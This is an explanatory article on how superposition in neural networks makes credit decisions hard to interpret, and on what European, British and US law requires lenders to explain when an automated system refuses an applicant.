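# What Regulators Can Demand from AI Interpretability When Models Store Features in Superposition

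## How neural networks pack many features into few dimensions

When a lender turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why, data protection law in Europe and credit law in the United States oblige the lender to answer in some form. If a points-based scorecard made the decision, an employee can see which items lost the applicant the most points, because the score is a sum over named items. If a neural network made it, the employee can print every number the network computed, but the numbers aren't labeled. Current methods can only partly determine which properties of the applicant the numbers represent and whether those properties affected the refusal.

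Much of the difficulty comes from *superposition*, in which a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "income is irregular". Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition in 2022, after experiments on very small networks, to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory and the methods that grew out of it.

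### Activations, directions and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called *activations*. Each position in the list is a neuron, so a layer of 1,000 neurons describes every applicant by 1,000 numbers, or a point in 1,000-dimensional space.

Interpretability researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space, which may run across many neurons. For an applicant who has the feature, the activations contain some amount of its direction, and the whole list is the sum of such contributions:

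h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here h is the list of activations, fᵢ is the value of feature i for this applicant, wᵢ is the direction of that feature, and d is the number of features. The equation is a hypothesis about trained networks, and it has exceptions. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models that found some quantities vary along curves and some concepts spread over several dimensions.

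A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If there are no more features than dimensions, each feature can have its own perpendicular direction, and measuring how far h extends along wᵢ reads feature i without any contribution from the others. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one of them also includes part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an error called *interference*.

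Shi and colleagues use Prieto and colleagues' definition, under which a set of features is in superposition if each feature overlaps with at least one other in the set and a single *decoder* can recover all of them to a stated accuracy. A decoder is any procedure that reads feature values back from the activations. They measure accuracy with R², which compares the decoder's squared error with the feature's variance across applicants. R² is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than giving every applicant the average value. Without the recovery condition, the definition would also cover overlapping features that the network has garbled.

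Under this definition, a network can have *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several things, without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for "income is irregular" and one for "rent is overdue". If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both properties and can no longer be given a single label. But the two directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features exactly. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists other ways that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, including regularisation during training and noise that leads a network to store features redundantly. An audit report that finds polysemantic neurons has therefore shown that neurons are the wrong unit to label, but not that any feature interferes with another.

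### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, and it translates readily into credit. A layer has a single neuron and must carry two features. Let f₁ be 1 if the applicant's salary has stopped and 0 otherwise, and let f₂ be 1 if the applicant has taken out a payday loan and 0 otherwise. Each is true of a share p of applicants, independently of the other. The network stores them in opposite directions:

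h = f₁ − f₂

One decoder for this layer uses the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). A linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, and the best one for f₁ is p + h/2. With p = 0.01, the decoders give the following readings.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | h | ReLU reading of f₁ | Best linear reading of f₁ |
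|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Salary stopped only | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Payday loan only | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Both properties | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU decoder errs only on applicants with both properties, who make up a share p² of the total. The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

or about 0.99 at p = 0.01. The linear decoder gets exactly 0.5, however rare the properties are, because half the variation in h comes from the other feature. Its reading for payday-loan customers is −0.49 on a property they do not have.

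For almost every applicant, the network encodes whether a salary has stopped, but a linear tool is too simple to detect it. An auditor who knew only the linear result might wrongly conclude that the network barely encodes this information. Auditors could make the same mistake with probes, the small classifiers they train to look for one named property, because many probes are linear.

For the applicant with both properties, h is 0, just as it is for someone with no warning signs. No decoder can distinguish the two from h, and the network's later layers can't either if h is all they receive. If a lender refused this applicant and gave "your salary has stopped" as the reason, the statement would be true, but that fact could not have influenced the decision through this layer.

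Training can settle on this arrangement because sharing the neuron produces less error than giving it to f₁ alone. If the neuron represents only f₁ and f₂ is always read as zero, the expected squared error is p, or 0.01. If the two features share the neuron, the error is 2p², or 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

Assuming independence overstates how well the decoder works, though. People whose salary has stopped are presumably more likely than others to take payday loans. If one in five of them has done so, with p still at 0.01, the R² of the ReLU decoder drops from 0.99 to about 0.80. Shi and colleagues note that opposite directions suit features that rarely occur together, and that features that often occur together may need separate directions. However, a network learns its arrangement from past applicants, and the mix of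 applicants can change afterwards. If a downturn raised p to 0.1, the same decoder's R² would fall to 0.89, even with independent features and an unchanged network.

Small trained networks do behave this way. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt the experiment of Elhage and colleagues with a 20-dimensional layer and between 20 and 160 features. With 20 features, each ended up with its own direction. With 40 features, each zero 30% of the time, 74% of them shared directions. When features were zero at least 80% of the time, no feature had its own direction in any run with more features than dimensions.

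Bal also trained a network to fit 32 features of declining importance into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the 10 least important altogether. "Importance" here is the weight of a feature in the training error. In a credit model, the equivalent would be how much a property helps to predict default, which may have little to do with how much that property matters to the applicant.

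### From two features to thousands

With many features the overlaps can be far smaller than in the two-feature case, but they cannot vanish. The *Welch bound* gives the minimum. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same or the opposite direction. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions this comes to about 0.03. No training method can get below that figure, and an actual network may do a good deal worse.

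Superposition is workable only because most features are absent from most inputs. Even overlaps as small as 0.03 add up when many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues also give a bound on the sum of all squared overlaps, d(d − m)/m, which in this example is nine per feature, compared with a squared overlap of one for each feature with itself. Suppose each feature is independently active for 1% of applicants, so that about 100 are active at once. Even in the best-spread arrangement, a plain reading along one direction then has a typical error of about 0.3, where the signal to be detected is 1. The error falls to about 0.1 if only 10 features are active at once, and rises to 1.5, more than the signal, if half of all features are active.

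A better decoder can remove some of this error, so it matters a great deal which decoders one allows. Shi and colleagues distinguish four classes:

- linear decoders;
- linear decoders followed by a simple nonlinear step such as the ReLU;
- sparse optimisation, which looks for a small set of active features that would produce the observed activations;
- any procedure whatsoever.

Linear decoding needs far more dimensions than sparse optimisation. Suppose a layer must allow any combination of k active features, out of d candidates, to be read back. Garg and colleagues proved that a single linear decoder needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of k. Sparse optimisation can recover the features from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(d/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore requires roughly four times as many dimensions for linear decoding and roughly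 twice as many for sparse optimisation.

That guarantee holds only under conditions that a lender's network may not meet. The directions must satisfy a precise mathematical requirement, and spacing them well does not ensure that they do. For example, three directions in a plane are spread as widely as possible when they are 120 degrees apart, yet they sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active looks like an input with none. Decoding also requires knowing the directions. Nobody has a list of them for a trained credit model, so researchers have to estimate them from the activations, for instance with sparse autoencoders.

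Bereska and colleagues estimated how much superposition occurs in neural networks. They calculated a layer's "effective features", the number of neurons it would need to hold the same content without interference, and divided that by the number of neurons it has. In toy models, where the right answer is known, their estimate correlated at 0.94 with the truth. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more effective features than neurons. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the ratio peaked in the early layers and then declined. The amount of superposition therefore depends on the task and the layer, and a regulator should not assume it occurs in every neural network. The estimates also rely on sparse autoencoders, so errors in the autoencoders affect the estimates.

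### Which credit models have the problem

Scorecards and tree ensembles do not have superposition, because neither learns an internal space in which properties share directions. A typical scorecard adds up points for named items such as income or past arrears. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which splits applicants on one named input after another. An ensemble can be very hard to explain because thousands of splits interact, but each split tests an identifiable quantity.

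Neural networks do learn such a space. In lending, these include ordinary networks that use application data, language models, and transformers trained on transaction histories. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence, such as a text or a list of payments, and combines information from across it.

The best-documented lender in this group is Nubank, the Latin American digital bank. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) describe its model, nuFormer, in *Your Spending Needs Attention*. It converts each transaction into a short string of symbols for the direction of the payment, the amount (in 21 bands), the date and the text description. A transformer reads up to 2,048 of these symbols and condenses them into a list of 1,024 numbers in the larger version they tested and 256 in the smaller. A second network combines that list with conventional data, including credit bureau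 scores, to predict whether the customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later.

On the bank's test data, nuFormer's AUC was 1.25% higher than that of the previous model, a tree ensemble. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Braithwaite and colleagues put the gain at three times what a successful model upgrade usually brings.

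NuFormer's learned features made some of the hand-built transaction features redundant, and the team could remove 90% of the redundant ones with no loss of performance. This matters to anyone who has to explain a refusal. The explanation would have cited hand-built features such as average spending over a period, but the learned features that replace them are unnamed numbers.

Nobody outside the bank knows how many features those 1,024 numbers hold. If it were 10,000, the Welch bound would put the worst overlap at 0.03 or more, and at 0.06 or more in the 256-number version. Braithwaite and colleagues aimed to measure predictive performance, so the case for superposition in nuFormer is an inference from theory and from evidence in other networks. That inference is reasonable because most customers presumably lack most of the properties that a payment history can reveal.

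Nubank introduced the model for credit underwriting in Brazil in late 2025, according to American Banker's *Nubank reports 45% revenue increase in latest earnings*. By the time Nubank released its first-quarter 2026 results, the model was in production for credit cards in Brazil and Mexico and for unsecured loans in Brazil (*Nu Holdings Ltd. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results*, 2026). One quarter later, the bank had 139 million customers and said the model powered underwriting across the company (*Nu Holdings Ltd. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results*, 2026).

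Other financial firms have published similar work without documenting its use in live lending. Revolut's PRAGMA, a family of transformers with up to a billion parameters, was trained on 24 billion banking events. Its developers tested the models on credit scoring, among other tasks, and Braithwaite and colleagues describe the results as offline evaluations. Visa has trained a comparable model on card transactions.

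### How common such models are

They are still the exception among lenders. Braithwaite and colleagues write that most production systems compress transaction histories into hand-built features and feed those to tree ensembles.

European supervisors found much the same. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI’s impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that these banks rely mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring and use neural networks mainly against fraud. None of them used generative AI to score credit, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring. The ECB says those ten make up about 67% of the large banks that report having such a system in production, which implies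 that around 15 of the 110 banks in its 2024 data report one. The banks reported this information themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

Some published figures are much larger. Machado (2026) reports in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form. That figure covers everything from coding assistants to customer support, so it doesn't show how banks decide on loans. A count of lenders can also understate the problem, since a single bank of Nubank's size exposes more people to it than dozens of small lenders would.

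The name of the final model also doesn't show whether a system relies on unnamed activations. Braithwaite and colleagues tested a version in which a tree ensemble makes the prediction but takes the transformer's output among its inputs. An inventory would list that system under "gradient-boosted trees", even though some of the inputs its trees split on would be unnamed activations. A supervisor therefore has to ask where each input comes from.

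The business lender Slope has tried giving its credit model predictions with a plain meaning instead of a neural network's raw activations. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes the small transformer that makes these predictions from the payments between a business and one of its customers or suppliers. For each of the next 200 days, it outputs the probability that the next payment arrives on that day, plus the probability that none arrives within that period. In a test on real applications, using these predictions raised the approval rate by 18.2% at the same loss rate, compared with Slope's existing method of detecting regular payments.

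An explanation could then cite "regular income from this customer has probably ended", which a business owner can check and dispute. The explanation would be incomplete, because a language model labels each transaction with a counterparty and a category before CADENCE reads it. About a third of the money coming into these businesses arrives as generic transfers that could be revenue, a loan or the owner's own cash. Features built on recurring payments account for more than half of the feature influence in Slope's default model. If a borrower asks why the lender did not count a particular deposit as revenue, part of the answer may lie inside the language model.

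## What European law requires a lender to explain

In the European Union, the duty to explain a credit decision comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Consumer Credit Directive. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the current version of the directive has applied only since 20 November 2026. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds another right to an explanation, but a 2026 amendment has made it doubtful whether applicants can use it yet. A supervisor handling a complaint must decide whether a duty applies, who owes the explanation, what it must contain and what the lender may withhold.

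### When a duty applies

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71, in the preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to provide the same kind of information without being asked.

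In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, provided that the recipient "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The ruling matters because a lender might argue that it did not decide automatically, since a bureau produced the score and the lender only took it into account. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German bureau involved. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a lender had refused a man credit on the basis of a SCHUFA score, and he asked for information about the logic behind it. The law firm Michalsons adds that the Court left it to the German court to decide whether national law contains an exception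 for such scoring.

"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) paraphrases it as giving the score a determining role. A supervisor could check how often loan officers approve applicants who score just below the lender's cut-off. If they almost never do, the score is in effect the decision, even if an employee signs every refusal.

The Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold. Under Article 18(8) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), an applicant can request an explanation whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This right applies even if a loan officer was really involved in the decision, and even if the applicant received the loan. But the directive excludes loans secured by a mortgage, and it protects only consumers. Because it is a directive, supervisors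 enforce it through the national laws that implement it, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025 and apply a year later.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 5(b) includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score. It excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, which was the main use of neural networks at the banks in the ECB's workshops.

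### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the design requirements for those systems and the main duties of the companies that supply and use them. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

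Article 86 is in another chapter, and the Omnibus did not amend it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended commencement clause, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps that as the general date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also interprets the Omnibus as keeping the dates of obligations it does not specifically address.

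It is less clear whether an applicant can rely on Article 86. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the provision that makes those systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in one of the postponed sections. The text allows two readings. An applicant can argue that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists, while a lender can argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until Article 6(2) applies.

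The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for the applicant. It says "this Regulation" applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new date only if the design changes significantly from that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as an exemption from the postponed high-risk requirements, but the wording, read literally, covers the whole Act, including Article 86. The exemption also extends to later copies of the same model if the provider lawfully put the first one on the market before that date and has not changed the design.

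On the literal reading, a lender that keeps its present credit model may never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation for it. A lender that replaces a tree ensemble with a transformer after December 2027 probably would, since it is hard to see that as anything but a significant change. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining the same network on new data counts as one. For now, a supervisor who wants an explanation from a lender has a much stronger legal basis in the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

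### Who owes the explanation

Under the GDPR, the organisation that made an automated decision must explain it. This is partly why the Court in SCHUFA treated the credit score itself as a decision. Otherwise, the bureau would have told applicants that it had made no decision, and the lender usually doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. A bureau must now explain its scores if its customers draw strongly on them. The lender may also have to explain its own decision if it refused the applicant automatically.

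Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, has applied the rule to both companies in such a chain. The case in Datenschutzbehörde (2025) began when the privacy group noyb complained about the credit bureau KSV1870 and the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft on behalf of a customer the supplier had rejected because of an automated credit check. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the authority found the bureau's scoring unlawful and ordered both companies to disclose information.

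The Consumer Credit Directive puts the duty to explain on the creditor, even if another company built the model. A lender that buys scores or software therefore needs a contract that gives it enough information to answer its customers.

Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty to explain on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system. Stanciu (2025) points out a gap when a credit bureau runs the system and passes the output to a lender, which then refuses the loan. The bureau is the deployer, but the article covers only the deployer's own decisions, and the lender made this one. The applicant needs as much protection as if the lender had run the system. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR by interpretation and might do so again, but the wording of Article 86 makes that harder.

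Article 13 of the AI Act sets out the duties of a system's *provider*, usually its developer, to the deployer. The provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining the output. Article 13 gives applicants nothing directly, but if a lender buys its model, much of what it can tell them could come from the information Article 13 requires. These duties are among the postponed provisions, so if Article 86 already binds lenders, it does so 16 months before their providers must comply with Article 13.

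### What the explanation must contain

The most detailed guidance is in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough (paragraph 16). The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" (paragraph 20). It also gave her a score showing very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal (paragraph 27). An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency gave no further information, and the city authority responsible for enforcement accepted that (paragraphs 19 to 21).

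When CK challenged this, the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who proposed a much fuller disclosure. CK would receive the data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value (paragraph 24). The agency would also list the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information (paragraph 25).

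The CJEU required a fuller explanation than the agency had offered, and in a different form from the expert's list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result (paragraph 57). The applicant can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach that result (paragraph 58). The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets these requirements (paragraph 59).

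The Court based this on the purpose of the explanation, which is to help the applicant use her rights under Article 22(3) to express her point of view and contest the decision. She cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision (paragraphs 55 and 56). She must therefore be able to understand which of her personal data the decision used. The complexity of the processing does not excuse the company from explaining it (paragraph 61).

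For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court suggested that the national court could accept a statement of how far a change in the data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which a later section covers as a method. A lender might write:

> We used your bank transactions from the past 12 months and your credit bureau record. Your score was 590, and we require 620. If your salary had arrived in each of the past six months, your score would have been 640.

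An applicant can respond to this explanation by saying that her employer paid late or that her salary went to another account. A supervisor can check its last sentence by changing the payments and rerunning the model, without identifying any internal features. On this reading, a lender can meet much of the duty even if nobody can decode its network. But paragraph 62 covers only what a court *could* find sufficient in a particular kind of case, and a lender shouldn't assume that any true counterfactual is enough.

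The words "actually applied" also limit what a lender may say. If a lender writes that the model refused an applicant because it detected an irregular income, that is a claim about what happened inside the network, and it must be true. Paragraphs 64 and 65 support this reading. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the one the agency had disclosed, CK was entitled to the real profile and to an explanation of how the agency had arrived at it. A lender that explains its neural network with a simpler stand-in model also risks giving a false explanation, because the stand-in may reach the same answer in a different way.

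Paragraph 61 leaves unclear which data count as "used" in a decision. For a model such as Nubank's nuFormer, which processes a customer's payment history, "used" could mean every payment the model processes or only those that affected the score. A lender can list all the payments from its database, but it has to test the model to find out which ones affected the score. The judgment doesn't specify which meaning applies. Its purpose favours the narrower one, since an applicant who receives a list of a thousand payments still doesn't know what to contest.

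Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires the creditor to give a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its "significance and effects on the decision". If a loan officer weighed a model's score against a payslip, for example, the creditor has to explain how the score affected the decision as well as how the software works. The consumer may also express a point of view and ask the creditor to review both the assessment and the decision.

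The consumer has to ask for all this. Under Article 18(9), the creditor must tell the consumer about a rejection without delay, but the notice does not have to give the creditor's reasons. Where relevant, the creditor must also refer the consumer to debt advice. If the assessment relied on automated processing, the creditor must disclose that, the right to human assessment, and the procedure for contesting the decision.

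Article 86 of the AI Act requires the deployer to explain, in clear and meaningful terms, the AI system's role in the decision and the main basis for it. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) argues that the right still adds something, because information about the system's role goes beyond what the CJEU has so far required under the GDPR. For most consumer loans, the addition looks small now that the Consumer Credit Directive applies. It could matter more for a mortgage that a loan officer genuinely decided with the help of a model, because the Consumer Credit Directive excludes that loan and Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover the decision.

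### What a lender may withhold

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell CK more. The CJEU accepted that the right of access must not adversely affect the rights of others, including trade secrets, but added that this should not lead to a refusal to provide all information (paragraphs 69 and 70). A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which balances the interests and decides how much the applicant receives (paragraph 74).

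Austrian law had a general rule that excluded access wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance when the interests must be balanced case by case (paragraph 75).

The applicant and the supervisory authority can demand different things. The applicant is entitled to a short, intelligible explanation, but the company need not disclose the full algorithm to her (paragraph 60). Under Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR, the authority can obtain all personal data and all other information necessary for its tasks (paragraph 11). This should include the model, the applicant's inputs and a way to run the model on changed data, where the authority needs them to check whether an explanation is true. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy, which weakens the commercial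 argument against giving them access.

Article 18(4) of the Consumer Credit Directive also requires creditors to document their assessment procedures and the information they rely on. Article 18(3) limits that information to relevant and accurate financial and economic circumstances. It excludes social networks as a source, along with the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health and ethnic origin. An auditor can check from the records whether such data went into the model, but it is much harder to check whether the network inferred the same information from permitted data.

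### A fine for unexplained refusals

In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company. The commissioner's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that the company's algorithms had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, without human involvement. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not adequately fulfil its duties to inform them. The commissioner reduced the fine substantially because the company cooperated extensively and worked hard to improve its process. The company accepted the penalty. The fine made up nearly two-thirds of the roughly €775,000 in GDPR fines that the commissioner had imposed that year.

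The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that when software makes decisions about people, the organisation responsible must be able to explain the main reasons intelligibly. The announcement shows lenders that a poor answer is expensive, but it does not name the company, describe its model or quote the answers the customers received, so lenders cannot tell from it how good an answer has to be.

### Pending changes and British law

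Article 22 of the GDPR still has its original wording. The Digital Omnibus on AI states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from specific provisions such as one on using sensitive data to detect bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR itself in a separate bill, which would clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, agreement on the rest of the Omnibus package is expected in the first half of 2027.

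The United Kingdom has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A lender may now make significant decisions automatically on most of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data, and the strict limits remain mainly for special categories of data. The lender must still give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

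British law treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it, and anyone judging that must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This may lead to results similar to those under SCHUFA. The CJEU decided SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take them into account but are not bound by them. Neither the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive nor the AI Act is part of British law.

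The table sets out the duties in the order in which information reaches the applicant and the supervisor.

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 (from 2 December 2027) | A provider supplies a high-risk credit model | Lender, as deployer | Instructions for use and information for interpreting the output |
| GDPR, Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects; no request needed | Applicant | Existence of the automated decision-making, meaningful information about its logic, and its significance and likely consequences |
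| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(9) | Rejection of a consumer's application | Consumer | The rejection and, where applicable, the use of automated processing, the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Request about a solely automated decision, including a score on which the lender draws strongly | Applicant | Procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data the decision used, in a concise and intelligible form |
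| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Request about an assessment that involves automated processing | Consumer | Clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 (formally from 2 August 2026; practical effect disputed) | Request about an adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output | Affected person | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision |
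| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Applicant | Information about the decision, with ways to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it |
| GDPR, Article 58(1)(e) | Investigation by the supervisory authority | Supervisory authority | All personal data and other information necessary for its tasks |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as interpreted in Dun & Bradstreet | Company claims trade secrecy or protection of other people's data | Supervisory authority or court | The allegedly protected information, for balancing |

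## What United States law requires a lender to explain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 US law against discrimination in lending, requires creditors to give reasons for a refusal, whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B (12 CFR part 1002) and writes an official commentary on it. Since 2025, federal agencies have withdrawn or rewritten much of the material surrounding this duty, so a supervisor has to know which parts still bind lenders.

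### The adverse action notice

A creditor takes *adverse action* if it refuses credit on roughly the terms requested, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the creditor must tell a consumer its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. In an adverse action notice, the creditor must either state the specific reasons or tell the consumer that they can ask for them. Businesses have similar rights, but a business with annual revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it requests them.

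The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under the regulation, a creditor cannot simply say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. "Our model rated you as too risky" would presumably fail too, since it only restates the result.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example.

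The notice therefore describes how the system worked as well as the applicant. For the applicant whose stopped salary and payday loan cancelled out in a single neuron, "your salary has stopped" would be true but would be an inaccurate reason for the decision.

Regulation B otherwise requires little detail. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". The lender also need not disclose its pass mark or say what change would have led to approval. A notice that says "irregular income" could therefore satisfy Regulation B, whereas the CJEU expects a European lender to explain the procedure and principles it applied.

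Many lenders combine a score with a human review, and the commentary requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the score but a loan officer then refused, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score fell in a grey band between pass and fail and an officer then refused, the reasons must come from both stages. If one item, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the notice must name that item.

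### Choosing the principal reasons

Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but the commentary warns that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It names two acceptable ways of picking them from a credit score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average:

shortfall on factor i = average points for factor i in a comparison group − applicant's points for factor i

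The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant with all applicants, or only with those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. This choice can change which reasons the applicant receives, as a later section shows with numbers. The lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison.

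Both methods need a separate score for each factor. A scorecard provides these scores, but a neural network computes its output from all the inputs together. Before a lender can rank shortfalls, it has to divide the network's output among the inputs using an input attribution method, such as Shapley values. It is then hard to say what "substantially similar" means, because the network has no factor scores from which to calculate the commentary's averages. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation that studies technology in lending, describes how lenders can adapt their disclosures to machine learning, including by checking whether an explanation technique is reliable in their context. That check matters more than the choice of technique, since the legal test is whether the reasons are accurate.

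A lender also has to decide what counts as a "factor". For a model that reads individual payments, such as Nubank's nuFormer, a list of payments would be too detailed to help the applicant, and "transaction history" would cover almost anything. The regulation requires specific reasons but does not define how specific they must be.

### What the CFPB withdrew in 2025

The CFPB had addressed both problems in circulars, which state its views for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03 it wrote that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate the model, so the creditor must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

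The sample notice forms attached to Regulation B contain a checklist of common reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB wrote that a creditor may not tick the closest item if it is not the actual reason. It also said that if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business or goods.

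The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars never bound lenders or courts, but the ECOA and Regulation B do. Under the ECOA, a statement of reasons must contain the specific reasons for the action taken. The commentary has less authority than the regulation but more than a circular. It is the agency's official interpretation, and the ECOA protects creditors from liability when they follow it in good faith.

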